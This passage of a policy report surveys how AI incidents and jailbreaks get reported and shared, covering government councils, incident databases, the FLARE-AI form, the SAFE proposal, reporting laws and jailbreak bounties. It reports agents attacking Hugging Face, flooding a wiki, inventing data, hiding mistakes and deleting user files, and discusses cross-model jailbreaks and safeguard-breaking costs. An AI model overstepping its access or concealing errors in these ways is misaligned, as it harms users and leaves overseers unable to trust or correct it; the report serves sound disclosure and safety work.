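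On 1 July 2026 DHS established a replacement called ANCHOR-CI. It is a set of councils for discussion and advice, and does not operate a database of indicators. A council can cover a single sector, a region, an industry that spans several sectors, or a shared problem. DHS can renew ANCHOR-CI after its initial two-year term.

CISA has much more control over membership than it had under CIPAC. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains that the old sector councils largely organised themselves, whereas CISA must approve the new councils, their leaders and their members, and may appoint others. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a CyberScoop article by a former CISA official, adds that the agency's director can remove members.

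Central control could bring new members into councils whose membership had stagnated, and DHS requires councils to include members that vary in size and location. But companies may speak less freely in front of an agency that can remove them. HSToday notes that the founding notice leaves many details, such as record-keeping and ethics rules, to later bylaws.

Industry's main complaint is about legal protection. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections CIPAC had. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says the old protections covered antitrust and regulatory risk. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on them to talk candidly about vulnerabilities.

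CIPAC's legal basis looks narrower than these accounts suggest. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) describes CIPAC's exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires groups that advise the government to hold open meetings and keep public records. The founding notice quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* gives ANCHOR-CI the same exemption. The former CISA official says CIPAC never shielded records from freedom-of-information requests and calls the belief that it did "a common misconception", but FDD says CIPAC's members could speak without fear of such requests.

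Companies may therefore have overestimated how much CIPAC protected them. If so, copying its legal wording will not restore their confidence, and DHS would need to state what ANCHOR-CI covers or ask Congress for a real exemption.

### Arrangements in Europe

Two EU laws deal directly with private sharing groups. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires member states to let important organisations exchange threat data voluntarily, and these organisations must tell the authorities when they join or leave a sharing arrangement. The Digital Operational Resilience Act lets banks, insurers and other financial firms share within trusted communities if they respect business confidentiality, data protection and competition guidelines. Competing firms in Europe therefore have explicit permission to share, but no antitrust exemption as broad as the American one.

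Under NIS2, reporting an incident to an authority does not by itself increase a company's liability. This protection helps with one-way reporting, but competitors still have to work out what they may tell each other.

The United Kingdom started a government-run sharing partnership in 2013. Applicants had to be UK-registered organisations responsible for a network in the country, and they needed a sponsor, such as a government department or an existing member. Sponsorship lets small organisations join without supplying a minimum amount of data, but limiting membership to UK-registered organisations keeps out foreign defenders who may face the same attackers.

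### Proposed bodies for AI

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share AI security threats across infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was still going through government and there was no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026.

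IT-ISAC argues that a new body is unnecessary. It points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. The government can send AI threat data to existing ISACs, which know what their industries need. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is convincing for attacks carried out with AI, since a hospital that receives AI-written phishing emails needs advice suited to hospitals. The argument is weaker for failures of AI systems themselves, because a jailbreak may affect every industry that uses the same model.

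AI companies could also get a formal place in the existing system. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report recommending that CISA be the industry's lead agency. ANCHOR-CI might make such a designation less urgent, since its industry and cross-sector councils could include AI developers without one.

The government has given firmer instructions on software flaws. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm reported ones, and decide which patches are most urgent. Central validation could spare maintainers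 from each having to check the same convincing but false report. The order does not set membership rules or create new legal protection for companies that contribute.

A clearinghouse built around patches is a poor fit for many AI failures. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, said that when an AI agent uses access it should never have had, there may be "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". SAFE, the industry proposal he was discussing, would collect such cases and turn them into tests and detection rules that others can reuse. Its draft principles would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings, but the alliance was still asking the wider community to help write the guidelines when it announced SAFE in August.

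The White House also has an AI task force, which met on 12 November. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reports that members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents, but adopted no rule. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the group had left out CISA, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

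Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) for an AI threat fusion center with a wider remit, where government and industry would combine what they know. Her main example is a June 2026 dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company objected that the trigger was only a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman thinks the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along.

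She expects biological threats to be harder to handle than cyberattacks. Companies see few real cases of biological misuse, have no established channel for discussing them with the government, and cannot read the classified intelligence about who might attempt it. The proposal came from outside government, as did similar ones from three policy institutes. A fusion center would have to be among the most closed pools, since its members would handle both state secrets and working attacks. Outside researchers could then do little to check its conclusions, including a judgement that a jailbreak is serious enough to take a model off the market.

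## What the record of AI incident databases shows

The main public databases of AI failures are much more open than the bodies that exchange cyber-threat data. Anyone can suggest an entry for the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether to publish it. Contributors mostly send news articles, along with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The editors check that each submission alleges a harm or near harm involving AI, but not whether the allegation is true.

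Independent researchers run the AIAAIC repository, which also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists "controversies" among the things people can report to AIAAIC, so its scope is wider and an entry need not describe any harm.

The OECD's monitor draws on news reports, and software does at least some of the sorting. In one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), an explanation marked as AI-generated classifies the event as an incident because the news article describes deletions without consent. Software can identify whether an article describes an incident, but if the article is wrong, the entry will be wrong too.

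AVID catalogues flaws instead of incidents. MITRE's exchange limits who can read its reports, which protects contributors' secrets but doesn't establish whether a report is true.

| Database | Who can submit | What happens before others see an entry | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors accept or reject it and link related reports | 1,460 incidents |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | Reviewers check it | 1,478 incidents and controversies |
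| OECD monitor | No public submissions as of January 2025 | Software helps classify news reports | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AVID | Anyone | Operators filter submissions | About 40 vulnerabilities |
| MITRE exchange | Anyone | MITRE anonymises it and shows it to trusted members | Members only |

The AIAAIC figure comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), and the older AVID figure comes from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

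### What the counts mean

The AI Incident Database counts separate alleged events that someone noticed and submitted and that an editor accepted. The database can show that a kind of failure keeps happening, but not how often AI systems fail, because nobody records how much people use them. Its total rose from 657 in May 2024 to 1,460 by April 2026, but the rise alone doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous.

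The OECD's incident count is about six times that of the AI Incident Database, but its monitor has not necessarily found six times as much harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that the monitor sometimes records a news story that combines several events or themes. The AI Incident Database sometimes groups closely related events under one title.

Combining the databases can also count the same incident more than once. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combines 9,705 entries from AIAAIC, the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database, using one news article per entry. This stops a famous incident from counting many times within one database, but an incident that appears in all three can still count three times. Agreement between the databases is also weak confirmation, because all three may rely on the same article.

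News-based databases also omit most near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, the events journalists cover are a small and unusually serious sample.

AVID counts flaws rather than incidents. One flaw in a popular model might cause thousands of incidents and another might cause none, so the count is a poor measure of harm.

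### Why companies and governments have not joined

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He expected companies and governments to build their own collections and exchange data with it. In June 2026 he wrote that this federation "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

McGregor attributes companies' absence mainly to fear of lawsuits under product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from defective products. Courts can order a company to hand over its records of what went wrong. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor thinks the same legal ideas are spreading to AI, and cites lawsuits against OpenAI and a settlement by Character.AI over a teenager's suicide.

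Companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These can help engineers without anyone having to call something a harm. For governments, he thinks the obstacle is the politics of collecting evidence against powerful companies. Even the US consumer product regulator had to fight for its authority to publish hazard data, and that authority is still contested.

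There is good evidence that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting in other fields. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes call lawyers before safety engineers and hide forensic findings that might prove negligence. But the survey measured what physicians said they would do, and neither case involved AI developers.

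Companies may stay out of a reporting scheme because they expect little in return, even when reporting is fairly safe. The US government's indicator exchange lost most of its participants between 2020 and 2023, although a federal law still protected companies that shared. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, and that some left because they thought it was ineffective.

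Companies may also under-report incidents to protect trade secrets and their competitive position, since a useful report can reveal how they built a model or what its safeguards miss. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) compares this to the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting.

Sometimes a company doesn't know what its systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it several weeks later (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). No liability law could have made OpenAI report the attack before then.

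OpenAI's later behaviour fits McGregor's explanation only in part. In early September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode publicly. Eleven days later it published a reporting framework and six more incidents, in which agents had invented data, hidden mistakes or moved files onto the public internet. All six involved systems still in development, so they may have carried less legal risk than an injury to a customer. Public exposure can evidently lead a company to disclose more, but liability may still influence which incidents it describes.

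McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers and engineers work together to turn internal records into design requirements without creating new legal risks. This could make products safer, but it adds nothing to a shared pool and might make it harder for people harmed by a product to get evidence. He advises governments to start by collecting data on AI security incidents, because they already have institutions for security data and companies object less.

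Security is probably the easiest place to start, but starting there would leave out many of the harms that led to the lawsuits, such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable teenager. McGregor hopes governments will broaden their collections later. Until they do, people should not treat a national database of security incidents as a record of AI harm in general.

### One form for many recipients

A more practical difficulty for outsiders who find a flaw is knowing where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, including McGregor, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. Only two do all three: Anthropic's vulnerability programme and the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University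 that helps software companies deal with shared vulnerabilities.

These figures describe the systems' rules, and actual practice is less encouraging. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. The forms also vary greatly. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while MITRE's has 53. Most ask for the model's name but not its exact version or how the person accessed it, which a developer often needs to know to reproduce a fault.

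The team built a single form, also called FLARE-AI, for any flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody exploit it with bad intent?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A "yes" to the last question stops the submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which further questions appear. A person can fill in up to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory.

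FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw. These may include developers, government agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses which of them receive the report, or downloads it and sends it themselves. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports on its own servers.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the tool as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations when it launched in July 2026. One is the CERT Coordination Center, where experts review reports and contact the affected companies if they merit action, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

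Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI with real flaws they had found before, which helped the team fix confusing questions. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or gets flaws fixed faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave those measurements to future work.

### Anonymity, routing and false reports

Anonymity makes reporting safer for an employee who fears retaliation. It also makes false reports less risky for the sender, who has no reputation to lose, and leaves the operator open to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many.

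Confidential reporting lets the operator ask questions and notice repeated abuse, because the operator knows who sent each report but hides the name from everyone else. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to give them. Its design also includes scrambled reporter identifiers, which could link several reports from the same person without revealing a name. The identifiers would not link reports from somebody who used a new email address each time.

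An operator can also protect reporters by publishing less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narrative text with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. This makes people harder to identify, but it removes details that outsiders could use to check a claim. Keeping a detailed private version for investigators and publishing a simpler one would preserve more of the evidence.

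Sending a report to many organisations can warn every affected developer at once if the report is true, but it multiplies the time wasted if the report is false. If 12 recipients each got 100 false reports and needed 15 minutes to reject each one, they would spend 300 hours in total. A single trusted body that checked the reports first would need 25 hours.

A central check also has drawbacks. It delays real warnings, and a report that the checker wrongly rejects reaches nobody. Developers may also have to repeat some of the checking, since a flaw in one model may not exist in another. As with quarantined jailbreaks, urgent reports could go out immediately, marked as unverified, while one organisation checks the rest.

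Routing can also make one claim look like several. If a person sends the same accusation to four databases, somebody who finds it in all four may take it as independent confirmation. FLARE-AI gives each report an identifier that recipients could use to recognise copies, but it won't catch a claim resubmitted in different words. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team about floods of reports with small variations and suggested comparing the reports by meaning. That would help find duplicates, but software might also merge reports of two real events that happened to be similar.

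### What a flood does to a reporting channel

Software security shows what can happen when AI makes reports easy to write. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the subject on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They described duplicates, invented evidence, exaggerated severity and ordinary bugs presented as security flaws.

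Several also said that incorrect reports now often look professional. Duplicate reports can waste time even when the flaw is real. A speaker from the software company Broadcom said companies may find a flaw internally, then receive reports of it from outsiders months later.

Some people did not see a crisis. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE list is growing partly because more organisations are finding and recording flaws, and that only a small fraction of those flaws need urgent action. A few participants said the proportion of useful reports had risen, although their backlogs still grew. The CVE Program suggests that these teams may have better filters than teams with open submission forms.

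The forum is good evidence of the problems reviewers face, but weaker evidence of the scale of those problems, because people struggling with AI reports had more reason to attend and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run.

Participants also described useful automation, including MINT, a tool in development that checks whether the files and functions mentioned in a report exist before a person reviews it. AI can also help reproduce faults and draft records. But a speaker from NVIDIA warned that automated reviewers can fail without any obvious sign, and that people can manipulate them. An attacker might then get a batch of false reports through with one trick.

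In April 2026, NIST stopped analysing every CVE entry and began giving priority to some of them. This is a reasonable use of limited staff, but people who rely on its analysis can no longer assume that an entry without a severity score is harmless, because NIST may not have analysed it yet.

Prioritising reports would be harder for an AI incident database than for a software flaw database, whose staff can look for evidence that attackers are already using a flaw. An AI database's staff might instead handle deaths and large financial losses first, which would push near misses and unfamiliar failures to the back of the queue. An operator could reduce the risk of overlooking them by reviewing a random sample of the low-priority reports.

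Incident reports are also harder to check automatically. A report that a chatbot gave dangerous advice does not mention a file that software can look up. The FLARE-AI form has an optional field for a session identifier, which would let the developer find the conversation in its logs. But the company accused of causing harm would then control the best evidence, so an outside investigator may need access to the logs too.

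Most submissions to the AI Incident Database link to published articles, so a person who wants to flood it with invented incidents would usually need to invent the articles too. This filter is far from perfect, since AI can write fake news, and it excludes many true events that no journalist has covered. A form that accepts first-hand accounts can capture those events but needs more reviewers.

### Lessons from nine industries

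Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them have reporting systems besides independent databases. Wei and Heim found that few systems successfully combine learning from mistakes with punishing those responsible, because people are less willing to describe their errors to someone who may fine them.

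Mandatory reporting works best for serious events that a company can't easily deny. By one estimate, device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's main database because the law requires it. Mandatory reporting can also change behaviour. One study found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

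Companies may still exploit vague rules. Some states didn't require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Carmakers have similarly denied that faults were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for the same faults. An operator can therefore use a legal duty to identify who should report, but not to ensure that the reports are complete or honest.

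Voluntary systems are better suited to near misses and to problems that only employees or users have noticed. The leading example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines. The agency removes identifying details from reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish people. The regulator also involved the industry early in designing the system.

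The rail scheme copied aviation's model, including NASA as the host, yet most companies stayed out, so a neutral host is not enough to create trust. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete intensely, failures affect many industries, and there are almost no labour unions to help run a scheme. Their review covers only the United States and does not compare costs with benefits, so it is more useful for identifying possible designs than for determining which is best.

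For AI, combining mandatory and voluntary reporting looks more promising than using either alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It also suggests letting agencies share anonymised findings with other companies, which would give developers something useful in return. Agencies can also check the two sets of reports against each other. For example, if many users describe a failure that the developer never reported, the agency has a reason to investigate.

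### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the industry plan for confidential reports of AI security incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a model and puts learning ahead of blame.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft would require members to disclose cases in which an AI system entered another organisation's system without permission or breached confidential information. Members would also have to report some near misses, and any system that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

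| Deadline in the SAFE draft | Action |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on fixes |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour deadline, and Axios reported the others. Members would also preserve prompts and records of the agent's actions and permissions. An NVIDIA executive compared this material to an aircraft's flight recorder. SAFE could use it to check a company's account against evidence, which is not possible with most public incident databases.

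The same evidence could help someone sue the company that reports it. SAFE offers reporting companies no formal legal protection, a feature that helped NASA's system succeed. NVIDIA's deputy security chief said there had been "very little pushback", but companies can support a draft and still not submit damaging reports. If members do report serious incidents under these terms, that would be strong evidence that liability isn't the main obstacle to reporting.

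SAFE had not reached that stage in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. Because SAFE focuses on security, it also would not cover harms such as biased decisions and dangerous medical advice.

### Reporting laws

By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted incident-reporting rules specific to general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A provider can send a first report quickly and add the results of its investigation later. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*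 (2026).

European aviation law offers one way to make such reports more candid. A 2014 regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires the removal of identifying details, and limits punishment of the person who reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for Article 73. This would address fear of punishment, but people harmed by an AI system would still need a way to obtain evidence and seek compensation.

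California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. It also creates a channel for reports from the public. McGregor noted in June 2026 that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious cases, and that nobody had yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data on a large scale.

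H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would define terms such as flaw, near miss and incident more consistently and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. These definitions would matter for counting as well as for law, because two agencies can't usefully combine their records if one counts a near miss as an incident and the other does not.

Official reports will still need independent checks. Abraham and colleagues recommend supporting outside databases so that governments can compare industry reports with other evidence and find neglected areas. In the wiki episode, for example, outsiders used the site's edit history to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done, without waiting for the company to report it.

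## How jailbreaks are shared between AI developers

Publishing a working jailbreak is riskier than publishing most incident reports, because readers can use it until the developer blocks it. The largest AI companies therefore exchange jailbreaks privately. An outsider who finds one can publish it, submit it to a bounty programme or try to alert the developer, but each choice leaves somebody without information they could use.

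### The Frontier Model Forum exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit, supported by leading AI companies, that works on the safety and security of their most advanced models. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members take part, and the agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and biological weapons. A jailbreak that got a chatbot to encourage an eating disorder would probably fall outside it.

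| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Suspected attackers, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons, offensive hacking, acting autonomously |

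The Forum had already tried this informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models on a large scale and that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also publicly acknowledge the risks and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. These rules exclude universities, small security firms and independent researchers, who find many of the jailbreaks that members need to know about.

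Such strict admission criteria make a Sybil attack very unlikely, and a company caught submitting bad data would have a lot to lose. But the criteria don't cover the quality of a company's data, and even a careful member can pass on a poisoned jailbreak that it received from an outsider. Statistical defences are also weak with so few sources, since one compromised member would be a sixth of the pool.

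In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that exchanging jailbreak repositories and safety protocols had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. Members had also used the exchange to develop resources for dual-use prompts (requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose), including evaluation datasets and guidance on what models should output. The Forum planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers.

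The update does not say how many jailbreaks were exchanged, describe any checks on submissions, or measure whether the members' models became harder to attack. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear". The members could publish some of this information without revealing any prompts. For instance, one company could set aside some of its jailbreaks, let another train a classifier on the rest, and publish how the training changed the share of held-out jailbreaks the classifier caught.

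*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts to break them, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Google, which makes Gemini, belongs to the Forum, so membership evidently does not give every company equally strong safeguards. The test can't show whether the exchange helped, because outsiders don't know what Google received or how Gemini would have performed without it.

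### Copying and the admission of rivals

Expanding the exchange is harder when members also worry about competitors copying their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a February 2026 brief on this kind of copying, known as adversarial distillation. A developer that spots signs of copying has good reason to warn other developers, since the same company may be copying their models too. But if the copier belongs to the pool, it can learn from the warning how to avoid detection.

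The members therefore have a sound security reason to be cautious about admitting rivals. They also have a commercial reason to keep out a cheaper competitor, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which reason explains a refusal. Excluding a developer also reduces safety if the same jailbreak works on its models and nobody warns it.

One solution would be to give a company under suspicion the jailbreaks that affect its own models, but not the methods others use to detect copying. In the Gray Swan contest, each laboratory similarly received the attacks on its own models. However, a jailbreak that works on several models would still reveal a weakness in a rival's product.

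### Public collections and partial release

Researchers also publish collections of prompts that anyone can download. *FORTRESS* (2025), for example, tests safeguards against requests related to weapons, terrorism and organised crime, and part of its dataset is public. Open collections let small developers test their models and let outsiders find mistakes in the data. But attackers can also read them, and the public prompts may end up in models' training data, which would make test results less reliable.

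0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, publishes some details of every disclosed flaw and full details of only a few. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes the dataset, which 0DIN updates every week. Most records include the type of flaw, the affected model, the researcher's name and a summary of the risk. A small approved subset also includes the working prompts, the model's responses, variations for different industries, and signatures that help defenders recognise the attack. 0DIN plans to add to this subset as more records pass its review.

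Tiered access works because people need different amounts of detail. A policymaker can learn that a model has a serious flaw without seeing the prompt, but the developer usually needs the prompt to reproduce the flaw and check a fix. The operator can release the prompt more widely once it is less dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar approach to tests of biological risk. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes proposed reporting tiers that separate what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep private.

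0DIN vets each record before releasing it in full in its public dataset. Anyone can then download the prompt, including criminals. 0DIN has to judge correctly that a prompt is safe to release, because it can't recall copies if it makes a mistake. A prompt that no longer works on the model named in the record may still work on another company's model, or on an old open-weight model that nobody can update.

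Withholding prompts makes mistakes harder to catch, as does marking an item red under the Traffic Light Protocol. The operator therefore has to reproduce a flaw before publishing even a brief summary. 0DIN does make later changes easier to trace by giving each weekly release a timestamp and an identifier for the version of the code that produced it.

### Bounties and non-disclosure terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outsiders who want to warn a developer privately about a jailbreak often have no channel for doing so. Rich Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit professionally if developers treated outside testers better, but they also have direct experience of the problem.

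In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers found to have a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both offered bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then judged their submissions by criteria they could not see. Anthropic's terms applied to "even resolved" jailbreaks, and OpenAI's covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

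Other developers offered less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account of one report, but he sent it to the address the company gives for such problems.

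Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. Attackers can use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed, and the model's answers may be dangerous even after the developer has blocked the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want NDAs to keep protecting full prompts and harmful outputs, but they also want researchers to be allowed to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed.

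Companies may also want secrecy because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing and could become evidence in a lawsuit. This would explain why an NDA still applies after the jailbreak is fixed, although a company might also worry that old prompts will help people find new jailbreaks. Anthropic has written that researchers may be tempted to sell jailbreaks on the black market if they lack legitimate, well-paid channels.

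The terms are especially harmful when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a researcher who has reported such a jailbreak to one company under an NDA may warn the others. Some strategies found in the Gray Swan contest worked across model families, so such jailbreaks are probably common. The first company could share the jailbreak through the Forum but would not have to, and developers outside the Forum might never hear of it.

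Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, which may deter people who could earn a bounty elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the US government forced the company to withdraw the model. The openness may also reflect a difference in danger, since instructions for a biological weapon could remain useful to an attacker long after a software company has patched an ordinary security flaw.

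### What vendors will accept as a flaw

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Few of that 18% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
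|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors are most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' accounts, and less willing to accept reports of flaws that let a customer misuse the product against someone else. These numbers are small and describe written policies up to August 2025. A company whose policy does not mention jailbreaks might still fix one that someone reports.

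Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the problem had no demonstrable effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five cited difficulty reproducing it. These reasons are more convincing when a chatbot gives a silly answer than when it helps somebody plan an attack. Reproducing a flaw can be a real difficulty, but Longpre and Appel, whose proposal for reporting flaws appears below, suggest asking how often the bad output occurs. A jailbreak that works one time in five could then count as a flaw.

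Piao and colleagues quote Google's objection that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing all jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist, so it relies on feedback tools in its products instead of a disclosure programme.

The argument about a user's own session works for many ordinary security flaws, where the main question is whether an attacker can reach someone else's account. It works badly for weapons, because the people at risk are outside the conversation. The argument about fixing jailbreaks is stronger, because blocking one prompt may leave many similar ones working, and a bounty programme could spend its money on variations of the same weakness.

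Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, even a developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can use reports of new ones. They also tried Google's feedback tools and found that they could complain about a single answer but couldn't describe a jailbreak method or track what happened to a report. Google receives jailbreaks from other members of the Forum under the 2025 agreement, so it seems to object to the public disclosure process rather than to learning about jailbreaks.

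Piao and colleagues nevertheless count Google among the companies that most actively support reports of AI flaws, because it explains what it accepts and has a separate channel for abuse risks. A clear and detailed policy can therefore still exclude the flaw a researcher has found.

### A clearinghouse between researchers and developers

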